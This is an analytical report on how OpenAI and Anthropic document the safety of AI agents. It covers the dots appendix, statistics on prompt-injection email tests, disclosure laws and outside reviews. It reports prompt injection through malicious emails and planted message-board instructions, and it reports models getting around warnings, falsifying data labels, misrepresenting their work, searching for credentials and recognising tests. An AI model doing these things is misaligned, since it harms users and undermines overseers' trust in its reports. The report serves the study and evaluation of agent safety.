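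Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email or Slack, and often delegates parts of a job to subagents that work under it. The user can set a time budget that guides how long it works. OpenAI had tested the underlying model for the main card, but the harness had changed in ways that could affect safety. A dot receives a stream of emails that its user may never have looked at. It may still be working on a task when the user withdraws permission for part of it, and it may carry information from one job into the next.

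The appendix relies on the main card for almost everything else. OpenAI reused Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity and High rating for biology, and the appendix refers readers to the main text about ten times for safeguards and test descriptions. OpenAI did check that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests worked about as well in the new harness, and they blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and simulated attacks in both dots and Codex.

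This division of labour suits an agent product. The dots appendix covers dangerous capabilities in a few lines and devotes the rest to the agent, whereas most of the ChatGPT agent card was about biology. The disadvantage is that someone who wants to know whether a dot is safe has to find section 12 of the card for a model they may never have heard of.

OpenAI repeated several of the main card's tests with simulated time budgets from a few minutes to a year. More time made little difference. Astra tried to get around warnings in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and in 15.0% with a one-year budget. OpenAI cautioned that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting, so the lower rate might reflect less effort rather than more respect for warnings. These comparisons mostly concern the time setting, not the dots product, but OpenAI also ran the auto-review test in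 the dots harness and found similar results.

The workplace test compared harnesses more directly. OpenAI chose harder cases from the set it had designed for ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, and ran Astra on them both as a dot and in Codex. Severe misalignment occurred in 0.84% of the dots runs, slightly less than in Codex. That rate can't be compared with the main card's 3.0%, which covers misaligned outcomes of any severity on a different selection of tasks. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because dots had their own confirmation policy and their harness gave that policy higher priority.

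OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a separate post published the same day, describes other protections, including the agent's isolated workspace, secure sign-ins and Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot may do. The appendix doesn't mention Custom Rules, so it has no results on how reliably a dot follows them. It also has no test of delegation to subagents, although dots often delegate. When a dot delegates a task, an instruction not to share a document, for example, is useful only if the dot passes it on to the subagent.

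### Attack emails and what zero successes can prove

OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. A version of GPT-Red wrote the attacks and gave them realistic senders. It had details of the dot's confirmation policy, task and available tools, which is more than most real attackers would have.

Each run of the bulk test delivered 334 harmless emails and 166 attack emails. OpenAI completed 100 runs, with 16,600 attack emails, and recorded no successful attacks. In the runs its staff inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held off on acting on them and notified the user. In a second test, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time, rewriting the email after studying how the dot had responded. Each new version went to a copy of the dot that had not seen the earlier ones. Across 100 of these chains of rewrites,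 none of the 2,638 attempts succeeded.

The true success rate can be above zero even when no trial succeeds. The formula used earlier for ChatGPT agent's small manual tests, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper limit on that rate after n independent trials without a success. The limit is close to 3/n when n is large, and it depends heavily on what counts as a trial.

| One trial is | Trials without a success | Upper 95% limit on the success rate |
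|---|---|---|
| A run with 166 attack emails | 100 | 2.95% per run |
| A chain of rewritten emails | 100 | 2.95% per chain |
| One rewritten email | 2,638 | 0.11% per attempt |
| One email in the bulk test | 16,600 | 0.018% per email |

The smallest limit is hard to justify because the 166 attack emails in a run were not independent trials. They all reached the same dot, which may have become more suspicious after spotting a few. Counting runs instead of emails is safer. If attackers could succeed in 3% of all possible setups, 100 random runs would include none of those setups about 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, OpenAI would have needed about 3,000 successful defences, each in a separate run.

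The chains raise a similar problem because their attempts weren't independent. Using fresh copies of the dot prevented it from learning between attempts, but the emails in a chain were versions of one another, so a weak starting idea could have made all of them less effective. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of attempts per chain, here about 26, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same chain. With no correlation, the limit is 0.11%. With a correlation of 0.1, the attempts are equivalent to about 750 independent ones, and the limit is 0.4%. With perfect correlation, they are equivalent to only 100, one per chain, and the limit returns to 3%.

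Even 0.11% may not be negligible for an agent that reads email continuously. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the worst case the data allow, assuming the attempts are independent, rather than an estimate, and the real figure could be far lower.

The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test. Astra's training had already used GPT-Red's methods, so the test may miss the same weaknesses that the training missed. OpenAI doesn't report how often the same emails succeeded against a weaker model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A high success rate there would show that the attacks were strong and make the zero more impressive.

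Human testers impersonated colleagues, marketplace websites and other automated agents across email, calendar, shopping and business tasks. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and every attempt to add outsiders to internal meetings failed. But the first round revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. It acknowledged that known vulnerabilities remained, but judged the launch appropriate because exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or a combination of advanced techniques. Some attacks on dots therefore did work, which the two zeros alone would not reveal, but the appendix gives no count of them.

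### Changing permissions and long chains of tasks

OpenAI created new tests for problems that arise when an agent keeps working after its instructions have changed. One test introduced an event partway through a task, such as the user revoking a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, or 91.8%, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. The four flagged episodes were among the other 32, and OpenAI considered the limits in them somewhat ambiguous. With only 49 episodes, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. A dot that missed one explicit change in six would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 17.

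A second test measured whether a dot could keep the limits of different tasks separate. The dot completed an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one, all in the same environment. The limits often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI recorded no severe violations. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten.

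Some increase is expected because a longer chain has more chances for a violation. If a violation in any task counts and each task carries the same risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks implies about 1.3% per task, or about 14% over 12. The measured rate of 19.7% is higher. The difference could be due to chance, or limits may become harder to keep apart as work accumulates. Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget improved the result for the longer chains, which fits the second explanation.

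This may be the most important result in the appendix, because dots are meant to keep working far beyond 12 tasks. Even if the rate stayed at 1.3% per task, about 47% of 50-task chains would contain a violation. Ordinary users might see fewer, since OpenAI's test was unusually demanding, and OpenAI thinks most such violations have limited consequences. But a dot that arranges both a person's medical appointments and their work meetings could embarrass them badly by carrying one detail from one to the other. The main card could not have revealed this problem, because its workplace test treats each task separately.

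Another new test used notifications to nudge dots towards false conclusions or unauthorised actions. Dots passed all 151 tasks, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2%.

OpenAI also adapted auto-review to dots and tested how often it missed impermissible actions and how often it denied permissible ones, similar to its tests of Operator's injection monitor. To measure recall, it edited records of its employees' dots to make an action impermissible, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including payments, data disclosure and destructive actions. It then replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to see how many the reviewer would deny. Recall was weakest when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, a kind of ambiguity that had also caused problems in the other tests.

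### Later OpenAI cards

OpenAI kept publishing both addenda and full cards that autumn. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, is a separate update on models that already had an appendix in the Astra card. It includes tests of prompt injection, auto-review and warnings, but its safety chapter omits the Astra card's test of harmful requests to agents. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes that test. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from 30 October, covers a specialised life-sciences model, and most of its tests are on biology.

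OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is another general card with its own change log. OpenAI moved the assessment of catastrophic risks from near the end to the front, so the chapters with everyday agent tests now come later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the card in order and discusses no section on dots, though he skips results he considers unsurprising. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists recent cards for products as varied as an image generator and a cybersecurity model, but no separate card for dots. The appendix of 29 September therefore seems to be OpenAI's main safety document for dots, and the only one of its kind.

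How long the appendix remains accurate depends on which model dots use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new models for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API but does not list dots. If OpenAI moves dots to GPT-6.2 Astra, the September results will describe the previous model. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. A dot's user may see little of the work except those reports.

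## What disclosure laws and outside reviewers ask companies to document

OpenAI published the dots appendix 26 days after it released GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots run on. The main disclosure rules for frontier models, in California and the European Union, probably didn't require it to publish anything about dots, because they apply to models, and a new agent built on an existing model can fall outside them. Researchers who catalogue agents start instead with the product people use.

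### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says it imposes significant new disclosure duties on developers of large models. The final text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software.

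The report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed type. One type is expert help with weapons. The other two could easily involve agents: a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Everyday agent failures are far too small to qualify. Operator's unapproved egg order, for example, cost $31.43, and a mistaken purchase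 probably isn't one of the listed types.

A new harness doesn't change the trained model, so on the most natural reading of the law it does not trigger a report. But the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides what qualifies, and a company could count a powerful new set of tools as a substantial modification. The transparency report lists the model's intended uses, but the law doesn't separately require the company to revise that list when it later finds a new use for the same model.

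If the law had applied in 2025, it would probably have covered ChatGPT agent, which ran on a new model, as long as training that model had used enough computing power. It probably wouldn't have covered Atlas or Claude for Chrome, which brought existing technology into a browser, so both could still have launched without a new card.

Transparency reports are public, but developers can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers that do so must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may learn little from them about the agents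 a company runs internally.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission (2025) published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers providers of these models "and not AI systems". Signatories still have to consider the systems and software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model, because these can change what the model does and how well its safeguards work.

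Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model's capabilities, training and expected uses. It must justify why the company considers the systemic risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also documents the evaluations and safeguards and includes any available reports from independent evaluators.

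The Code comes closer than SB 53 to covering a new agent. Signatories must update a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and a material change in how the model is built into AI systems. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before release. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

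A new product therefore doesn't by itself trigger an update. Dots gave Astra its own cloud computer and let it work for long periods without supervision, which is plausibly a material change in use. But the Code mainly covers four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its case for accepting those risks still held, even if dots sometimes carried private information from one task into another.

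Most readers would not find out what OpenAI had decided, because the full report goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. An EU model report could therefore describe an agent well without the agent's users ever seeing the description.

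### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index documents deployed products. Its latest edition, published by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, covers 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, so it predates the return of confirmation tests in GPT-5.4's card and the dots appendix. Staufer and colleagues chose the agents from 95 candidates. Each had to be general-purpose, usable by the public without engineering skills, able to take several actions without step-by-step instructions, and either widely used or made by an important developer. The sample has 12 chat products with agent tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms where businesses build agents.

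For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no safety tests. A second person checked every entry, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded in any form, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments. An empty field therefore means that the team found no public information, though the developer may have run the test and kept the result private.

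The team found no information for 56% of the safety fields, compared with about 8% of the other fields. The missing share of safety fields was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no public internal safety results, and the team found no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without comparable safety results.

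The Index is inconsistent about how many agents have their own system card. Its main findings list four: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Its case study of ChatGPT agent counts only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The counts probably differ because the two passages use different definitions of a dedicated card. Codex had addenda and cards for its specialised models, while the Index's entry for Claude Code points to sections of the general card for Claude Opus 4.5. Two is the better count under a strict definition of a standalone agent card.

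Claude Code was nevertheless the only agent in the sample with information in all eight safety fields. This is good evidence that a general card can document an agent, but counting filled fields has limits. For third-party testing, the entry cites Gray Swan's benchmark, which compares models on tool use and doesn't test Claude Code with its own permissions and default settings. The Index also records only whether a result exists, so ChatGPT agent's failure to resist a third of active data theft attempts counts the same as a perfect score would.

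Staufer and colleagues argue that planning, tools, memory and policies produce safety-critical behaviour, so regulators and buyers "may risk false assurance from model-only documentation". Their strongest examples are companies that build agents on other developers' models. HubSpot's customers configure its Breeze agents, which run on OpenAI models that the customers can't inspect, and OpenAI can't foresee every use. HubSpot had an outside firm test its security but didn't publish the method or results. Perplexity's Comet browser had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the sample, but the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it.

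SB 53 doesn't fill this gap, because a company does not become a frontier developer merely by building a product on someone else's model. OpenAI must report on the model it supplies, but neither company has to publish a report on how the resulting agent behaves. A rule for models can miss dangers that come from the harness, but a rule for every agent would require companies to write thousands of documents, many of them for small variations on the same product.

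The first edition, for 2024, catalogued 67 agents under broader criteria. The second covers fewer agents in more depth and keeps only nine of the earlier fields unchanged, so readers can't compare the two to measure whether agent reporting improved.

### Risk reports and METR's review

Some evidence about agents appears in neither an agent card nor a general model card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic risks from the company's models are low. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors Claude when it works inside the company, restricts it with sandboxes and reviews the code it writes. These are properties of a harness that customers don't use.

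*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) describes itself as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. It finds a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would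 detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is a good argument for outside review, since the public report alone would have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring. But Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, but they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

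METR had much greater access and reviewed a different part of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Neither review helps much with choosing a browser agent. The August report focuses on catastrophic harm and treats it as less likely to come from customers' use of Claude than from Anthropic's own. A business still needs the system card to find out how often Claude falls for a fake invoice, and the risk report to find out whether Anthropic could detect a misbehaving agent on Anthropic's servers.

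### Did the law cause the move to general cards?

The dates rule out SB 53 as the original cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic covers computer use in a model card addendum |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the EU Code |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI publishes the ChatGPT agent card |
| 2 August 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5 card |
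| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers under the EU rules begin |

OpenAI published the GPT-5 card 53 days before the governor signed SB 53 and almost five months before the law's requirements took effect. Anthropic had chosen to cover computer use in a model document nearly a year before the signing. Companies can prepare for a bill before it passes, but SB 53 would have given OpenAI a reason to describe catastrophic risks carefully and no reason to omit tests of how often an agent asks before spending money.

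The European timing is closer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5's release, and enforcement was to begin a year later. But OpenAI had been publishing system cards for general models since GPT-4 in 2023, and the Code's full model report goes to the AI Office, not the public. The Code doesn't discourage standalone cards either, and OpenAI published one for ChatGPT agent a week after the Code came out.

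The companies' own policies explain more, because both tie the publication of test results to model releases. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly why it stopped writing standalone cards for its general-purpose agents, so any explanation of its motives is partly inference. The most likely reason is that once its main model could operate a computer, a separate agent card would have repeated much of the main model's card.

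The law may still encourage companies to keep publishing general system cards. Since January 2026, large developers have risked civil penalties in California if they fail to publish the required information about a new frontier model, and they can comply by including it in a general system card. A safety team with limited time therefore has good reason to finish that card first and add any agent results to it. This incentive could weaken if Congress overrides state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing no bill.

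So far, though, OpenAI has gone beyond the legal minimum. It brought back its confirmation tests two months after SB 53 took effect and published the dots appendix in September, although the law did not explicitly require either.

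## What readers lost and gained, item by item

The law required few of the agent tests in these documents, so OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to include. Operator's card reported five kinds of measurement that matter to someone giving an agent a task: its error rate on ordinary tasks, how often it asked for approval, its resistance to prompt injection, the performance of its injection monitor, and how often it raised false alarms or refused harmless requests. The ChatGPT agent card, also a standalone card, left out three of the five for agent tasks. Much of the loss therefore came before the move to general model cards, so the move can't have caused it.

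In the table, "measured" means the document includes a test result for the item, "described" means it discusses the item without one, and "absent" means it does neither. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| | Addendum, October 2024 | Operator | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Astra with appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Described | Measured: 13 in 100 tasks | Measured for data leaks only | Absent | – | Measured for damage to files | Measured in hard workplace tasks |
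| Confirmations | Described as advice | Measured: 92% | Measured: 91.0% | Absent | – | Measured: 94% | Measured as the effect of a policy |
| Injection by surface | Described | Measured: browser | Measured: text and visual browsers | Measured: browsing, tools, coding | Measured: coding, computer use, browsing | Measured: connectors | Measured: coding, tools, computer use, email |
| Monitor performance | Described | Measured for injection | Measured for biology, described for injection | Measured for deception and biology | Measured in a separate post | Measured for misbehaviour in coding | Measured for auto-review |
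| False alarms and over-refusal | Measured in chat | Measured | Measured for biology only | Measured as monitor precision | – | – | Measured |
| Product restrictions | Described as advice | Described | Described | Described | Described in a launch post | Described | Described |
| Red-team design | Described | Described | Described, mostly for biology | Described | Described | Described | Described |
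| Update record | Updates an earlier card | Dated section | Absent | Dated section | – | – | Dated change log |

### Ordinary mistakes, false reports and monitors

The most useful number that readers lost is the error rate on ordinary tasks. OpenAI chose Operator's 100 prompts to resemble what people would ask for, so the 13 errors roughly indicated how often it would make mistakes in everyday use. The Astra card's 3.0% isn't directly comparable with that 13%, because OpenAI designed Astra's workplace tasks to be "intentionally adversarial" and counted outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases. One of Operator's 13 errors, a medication reminder with the wrong date, might not count towards Astra's 3.0%.

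OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff is closer to a forecast, because the tasks were real. Apart from the rare serious cases, the monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour, such as overstated confidence, in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol, although Astra had fewer flags in total. Both findings are useful to a company with a coding agent, but they don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes in other tasks, such as booking a train.

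Readers gained a much better account of whether agents report their work truthfully. Operator's card has no test of this, and the ChatGPT agent card has only an anecdote in its biology chapter. According to OpenAI, when the agent couldn't install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. The GPT-5 card, published three weeks later, included measured rates for similar failures. By September 2026, OpenAI could report that Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely to fail to admit that its search tool was unavailable.

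The Astra card also covers the danger of one agent taking instructions from another, which hardly existed when Operator came out. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task and planted a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

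General cards also have more room for outside testers, who sometimes warn against trusting their own results. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in at least 41% of samples at the two reasoning settings OpenAI reports. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

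Readers gained detail about what monitors detect but lost information about false alarms. For Operator, OpenAI published the injection monitor's recall and its false alarms, so readers could estimate how many of its alarms would be real. For GPT-5.5's misbehaviour monitor, OpenAI reported clear and borderline cases separately, which is more informative than a single average. The monitor rated nearly all the clear cases as serious, but did so only 69% of the time on 63 borderline ones. That section gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't make the same estimate for this monitor.

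OpenAI's models received much more red teaming over time, but little of the increase concerned agents. OpenAI named more than 40 individual testers and two organisations in Operator's card. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, and Microsoft's team alone ran almost a million adversarial conversations. Most of the campaigns dealt with violence, biology or jailbreaks.

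### How often does the agent ask before acting?

On this question, OpenAI's cards report 92% for Operator, 91.0% for ChatGPT agent and 0.94 for GPT-5.5. These figures come from at least two versions of the test, and probably three, so the apparent slight dip and recovery may not be real.

| Published | Operator based on GPT-4o | Operator based on o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
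| January 2025 | 92% | | | | |
| May 2025 | 92% | 94% | | | |
| July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% | | |
| April 2026 | | | | 94% | 94% |

The original Operator scored 92% in January and 90.8% in July. The o3 version fell from 94% to 92.1% between May and July. OpenAI doesn't explain either change. It may have altered the test cases, the grading or the agents themselves. Since both scores fell by one to two points, the July test was probably a little harsher. The July scores are therefore the right baseline for ChatGPT agent, which scored 0.2 points above the original Operator and 1.1 below the o3 version. Comparing it with January's 92% would make it look worse than the original Operator, when the two are effectively tied.

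Even these small differences may be due to chance. If January's 92% was a simple share of 607 tasks, sampling error alone could move it by about two points either way. OpenAI calls it an "average recall percentage" but doesn't explain how it averaged across the 20 categories of risky action, though the method can change the figure considerably. For example, if an agent asks before all of 90 purchases but only five of ten deletions, its recall is 95% when every action counts equally and 75% when every category does.

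The larger problem is that no model has a published score on both the July 2025 test and the newer one, so readers can't directly compare ChatGPT agent's 91.0% with GPT-5.5's 94%. The newer test could be easier or harder by several points. One run of ChatGPT agent on the newer test would have linked the two sets of scores.

Such a run may have been more feasible than it seemed. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it could no longer run some new chat tests on the original Operator, but two months later it published five results for the same Operator on agent tests. OpenAI may have kept the agent tests working separately, or run them earlier and held back the results until then.

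The agents' instructions also changed. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduced part of Operator's standing instructions, which Johann Rehberger had extracted. They told Operator to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages, and not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a basket. These rules are a more practical guide than the examples in Operator's card. They also show that Operator's asking did not depend on training alone.

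By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had made a written policy an explicit part of the design, so both the instructions and the models differ across the series.

The scores for spending money are easier to compare because they are all close to the maximum, so differences between the tests matter less. They are good evidence that OpenAI's agents usually asked before buying something under test conditions, but they can't show whether agents became better at asking before editing a document or moving a file.

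In the Astra card, OpenAI measured how the confirmation policy affected outcomes in the workplace tasks. The policy cut misaligned outcomes from 19.7% to 7.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 13.5% to 5.7% for Terra, a larger effect than it had on Astra. Service disruptions, however, rose from 0.8% to 1.0% for Sol and from zero to 0.3% for Astra, although changes this small could be due to chance. Outcomes are closer to what users care about than the number of questions an agent asks. But a user deciding whether to leave an agent unattended also needs to know whether it will stop and wait at the right moment, and OpenAI's outcome rates don't separate that from other ways of avoiding harm.

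### Where the product details went

Much of what someone needs to know about an agent product is outside the system cards, as it was when OpenAI wrote standalone cards.

| Product detail | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Operator's takeover mode for passwords and payments | Launch page |
| Wording of Operator's confirmation rule | Extracted system prompt |
| ChatGPT agent's website blocklist also covering connectors | Help page |
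| ChatGPT agent's signed web requests | Outside catalogue |
| Advice on keeping login details away from Claude | Developer guide |
| Approvals and blocked sites in Claude for Chrome | Launch post |
| Custom Rules for dots | Security post |

The signed requests matter to people other than the user. According to the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request, along with a header that identifies ChatGPT. A shop could use these to recognise the agent and decide whether to allow it access. The July card covers the agent's other protections in some detail but doesn't mention the signature or the header.

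As early as Operator's card, OpenAI cited its developer documentation for safe practices in the API section. This was sensible, because developers need working instructions more than they need a safety report. But anyone assessing the API version had to read a guide that explained how to set up safeguards and was a poor source of evidence on how well they worked.

Help pages and launch posts usually explain what a safeguard does and how to turn it on, but not how often it fails. Claude for Chrome's launch post was an exception, reporting attack success rates across 123 test cases. A company can also rewrite a help page without keeping the old version, so a customer who loses money may struggle to establish which protections applied at the time.

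When OpenAI launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, neither the ChatGPT agent card nor the GPT-5 card fitted it well. OpenAI relied mostly on the agent card, which described a different harness. The GPT-5 card was newer, but its rule of switching to cached web pages doesn't suit an agent that needs live ones.

Other information about Atlas was in a guide to its data controls. According to a summary of the guide by the security vendor Magic Mirror Security, Atlas briefly processes page content to create memory summaries, after filtering out passwords and payment card numbers. OpenAI had disabled memory for ChatGPT agent so that attackers couldn't steal from it. Someone considering Atlas would therefore want to know whether its agent could read the new summaries, but a system card written three months before the launch couldn't include that.

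Magic Mirror Security also found no OpenAI documentation on whether ChatGPT could read certain less visible parts of a page, such as embedded frames from other sites. A vendor has a commercial reason to point out such gaps, and OpenAI may have filled them since. In the July results, ChatGPT agent scored higher in its text browser than in its visual one. Readers who don't know how Atlas takes in a page can't tell which result is the better guide to Atlas, if either is.

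By the end of 2025, a careful Atlas user had to read five public sources: the July card, the launch announcement, a social media post by OpenAI's head of security, the data guide and the December post on automated attacks. None of them gave a success rate for attacks on Atlas with its safeguards on.

### Saturated tests, secrecy and changed products

OpenAI had good reasons for removing some tests, and readers lost little when it did. Its standard test of forbidden content no longer distinguished between models. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in six of the eight categories, and OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing the results. OpenAI also removed two image tests from the GPT-5.5 card because it was already measuring the same harms elsewhere.

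Saturation doesn't explain the most important losses. An agent that makes 13 errors in 100 tasks has plenty of room to improve, and so does one that fails to ask for approval in one case out of 11. OpenAI stopped publishing the error result after January 2025 and left the approval result out of the GPT-5 card.

Other gaps are due to secrecy. The GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent cards both leave out some of OpenAI's defences against prompt injection to keep them from attackers. That reason would not justify leaving out how often an agent emails the wrong person or refuses a harmless errand.

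The confirmation scores most likely went missing because the product had changed. They disappeared with GPT-5, which mostly answered questions, and returned once OpenAI's main model could operate a computer. The timing fits this explanation well, but the scores were missing for almost eight months, during which OpenAI released Atlas.

None of these reasons explains why OpenAI left out the error test. ChatGPT agent did the same kinds of errands as Operator, the test was far from saturated, and a list of misdirected emails wouldn't help an attacker. OpenAI hasn't given a reason. The work involved may have played a part, since someone has to judge whether each mistake was harmful and reversible. But the test had only 100 tasks, a small number for a company that later replayed more than 54,000.

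### The case for each form

A separate card is most useful when the developer treats the product as one system. Operator's card reported how often attacks fooled the model, how often the monitor caught them and which sites required supervision. From this, a reader can roughly estimate the risk to a user, though some of the necessary assumptions are doubtful. That estimate is much harder to make from several documents about different harnesses.

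Separate cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced Operator's main model after four months, and the o3 addendum was current for only eight weeks before ChatGPT agent came out. The ChatGPT agent card has no dated record of later changes to the safeguards OpenAI said it might revisit. It also has no entry for the two security flaws US government testers found that year.

OpenAI could have avoided some of this ageing by updating the ChatGPT agent card, as it did with two other cards. It added a dated section to Operator's card when it released the API version. In April 2026, more than eight months after publishing GPT-5's card, it added new results on the monitoring of that model's reasoning.

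General cards have sometimes depended on product cards too. The GPT-5 card refers readers to the ChatGPT agent card for OpenAI's biological threat model and bug bounty. OpenAI also reprinted the biology monitors' recall and precision without retesting them, because GPT-5 used the same monitors. This was efficient and preserved one set of system-level results, but a product card has to stay available after its product is retired if a newer card relies on it.

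The strongest argument for general cards is that they make comparisons routine. The drop in GPT-5.5's resistance to attacks through connectors was easy to see because OpenAI had printed its score beside those of three earlier models. The Astra card includes the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models in its workplace results. With the confirmation policy on, both had slightly fewer misaligned outcomes than Sol, the most capable of the three. That result could help a developer choose a model, but OpenAI would have had little reason to include it in a card for one product running on Sol.

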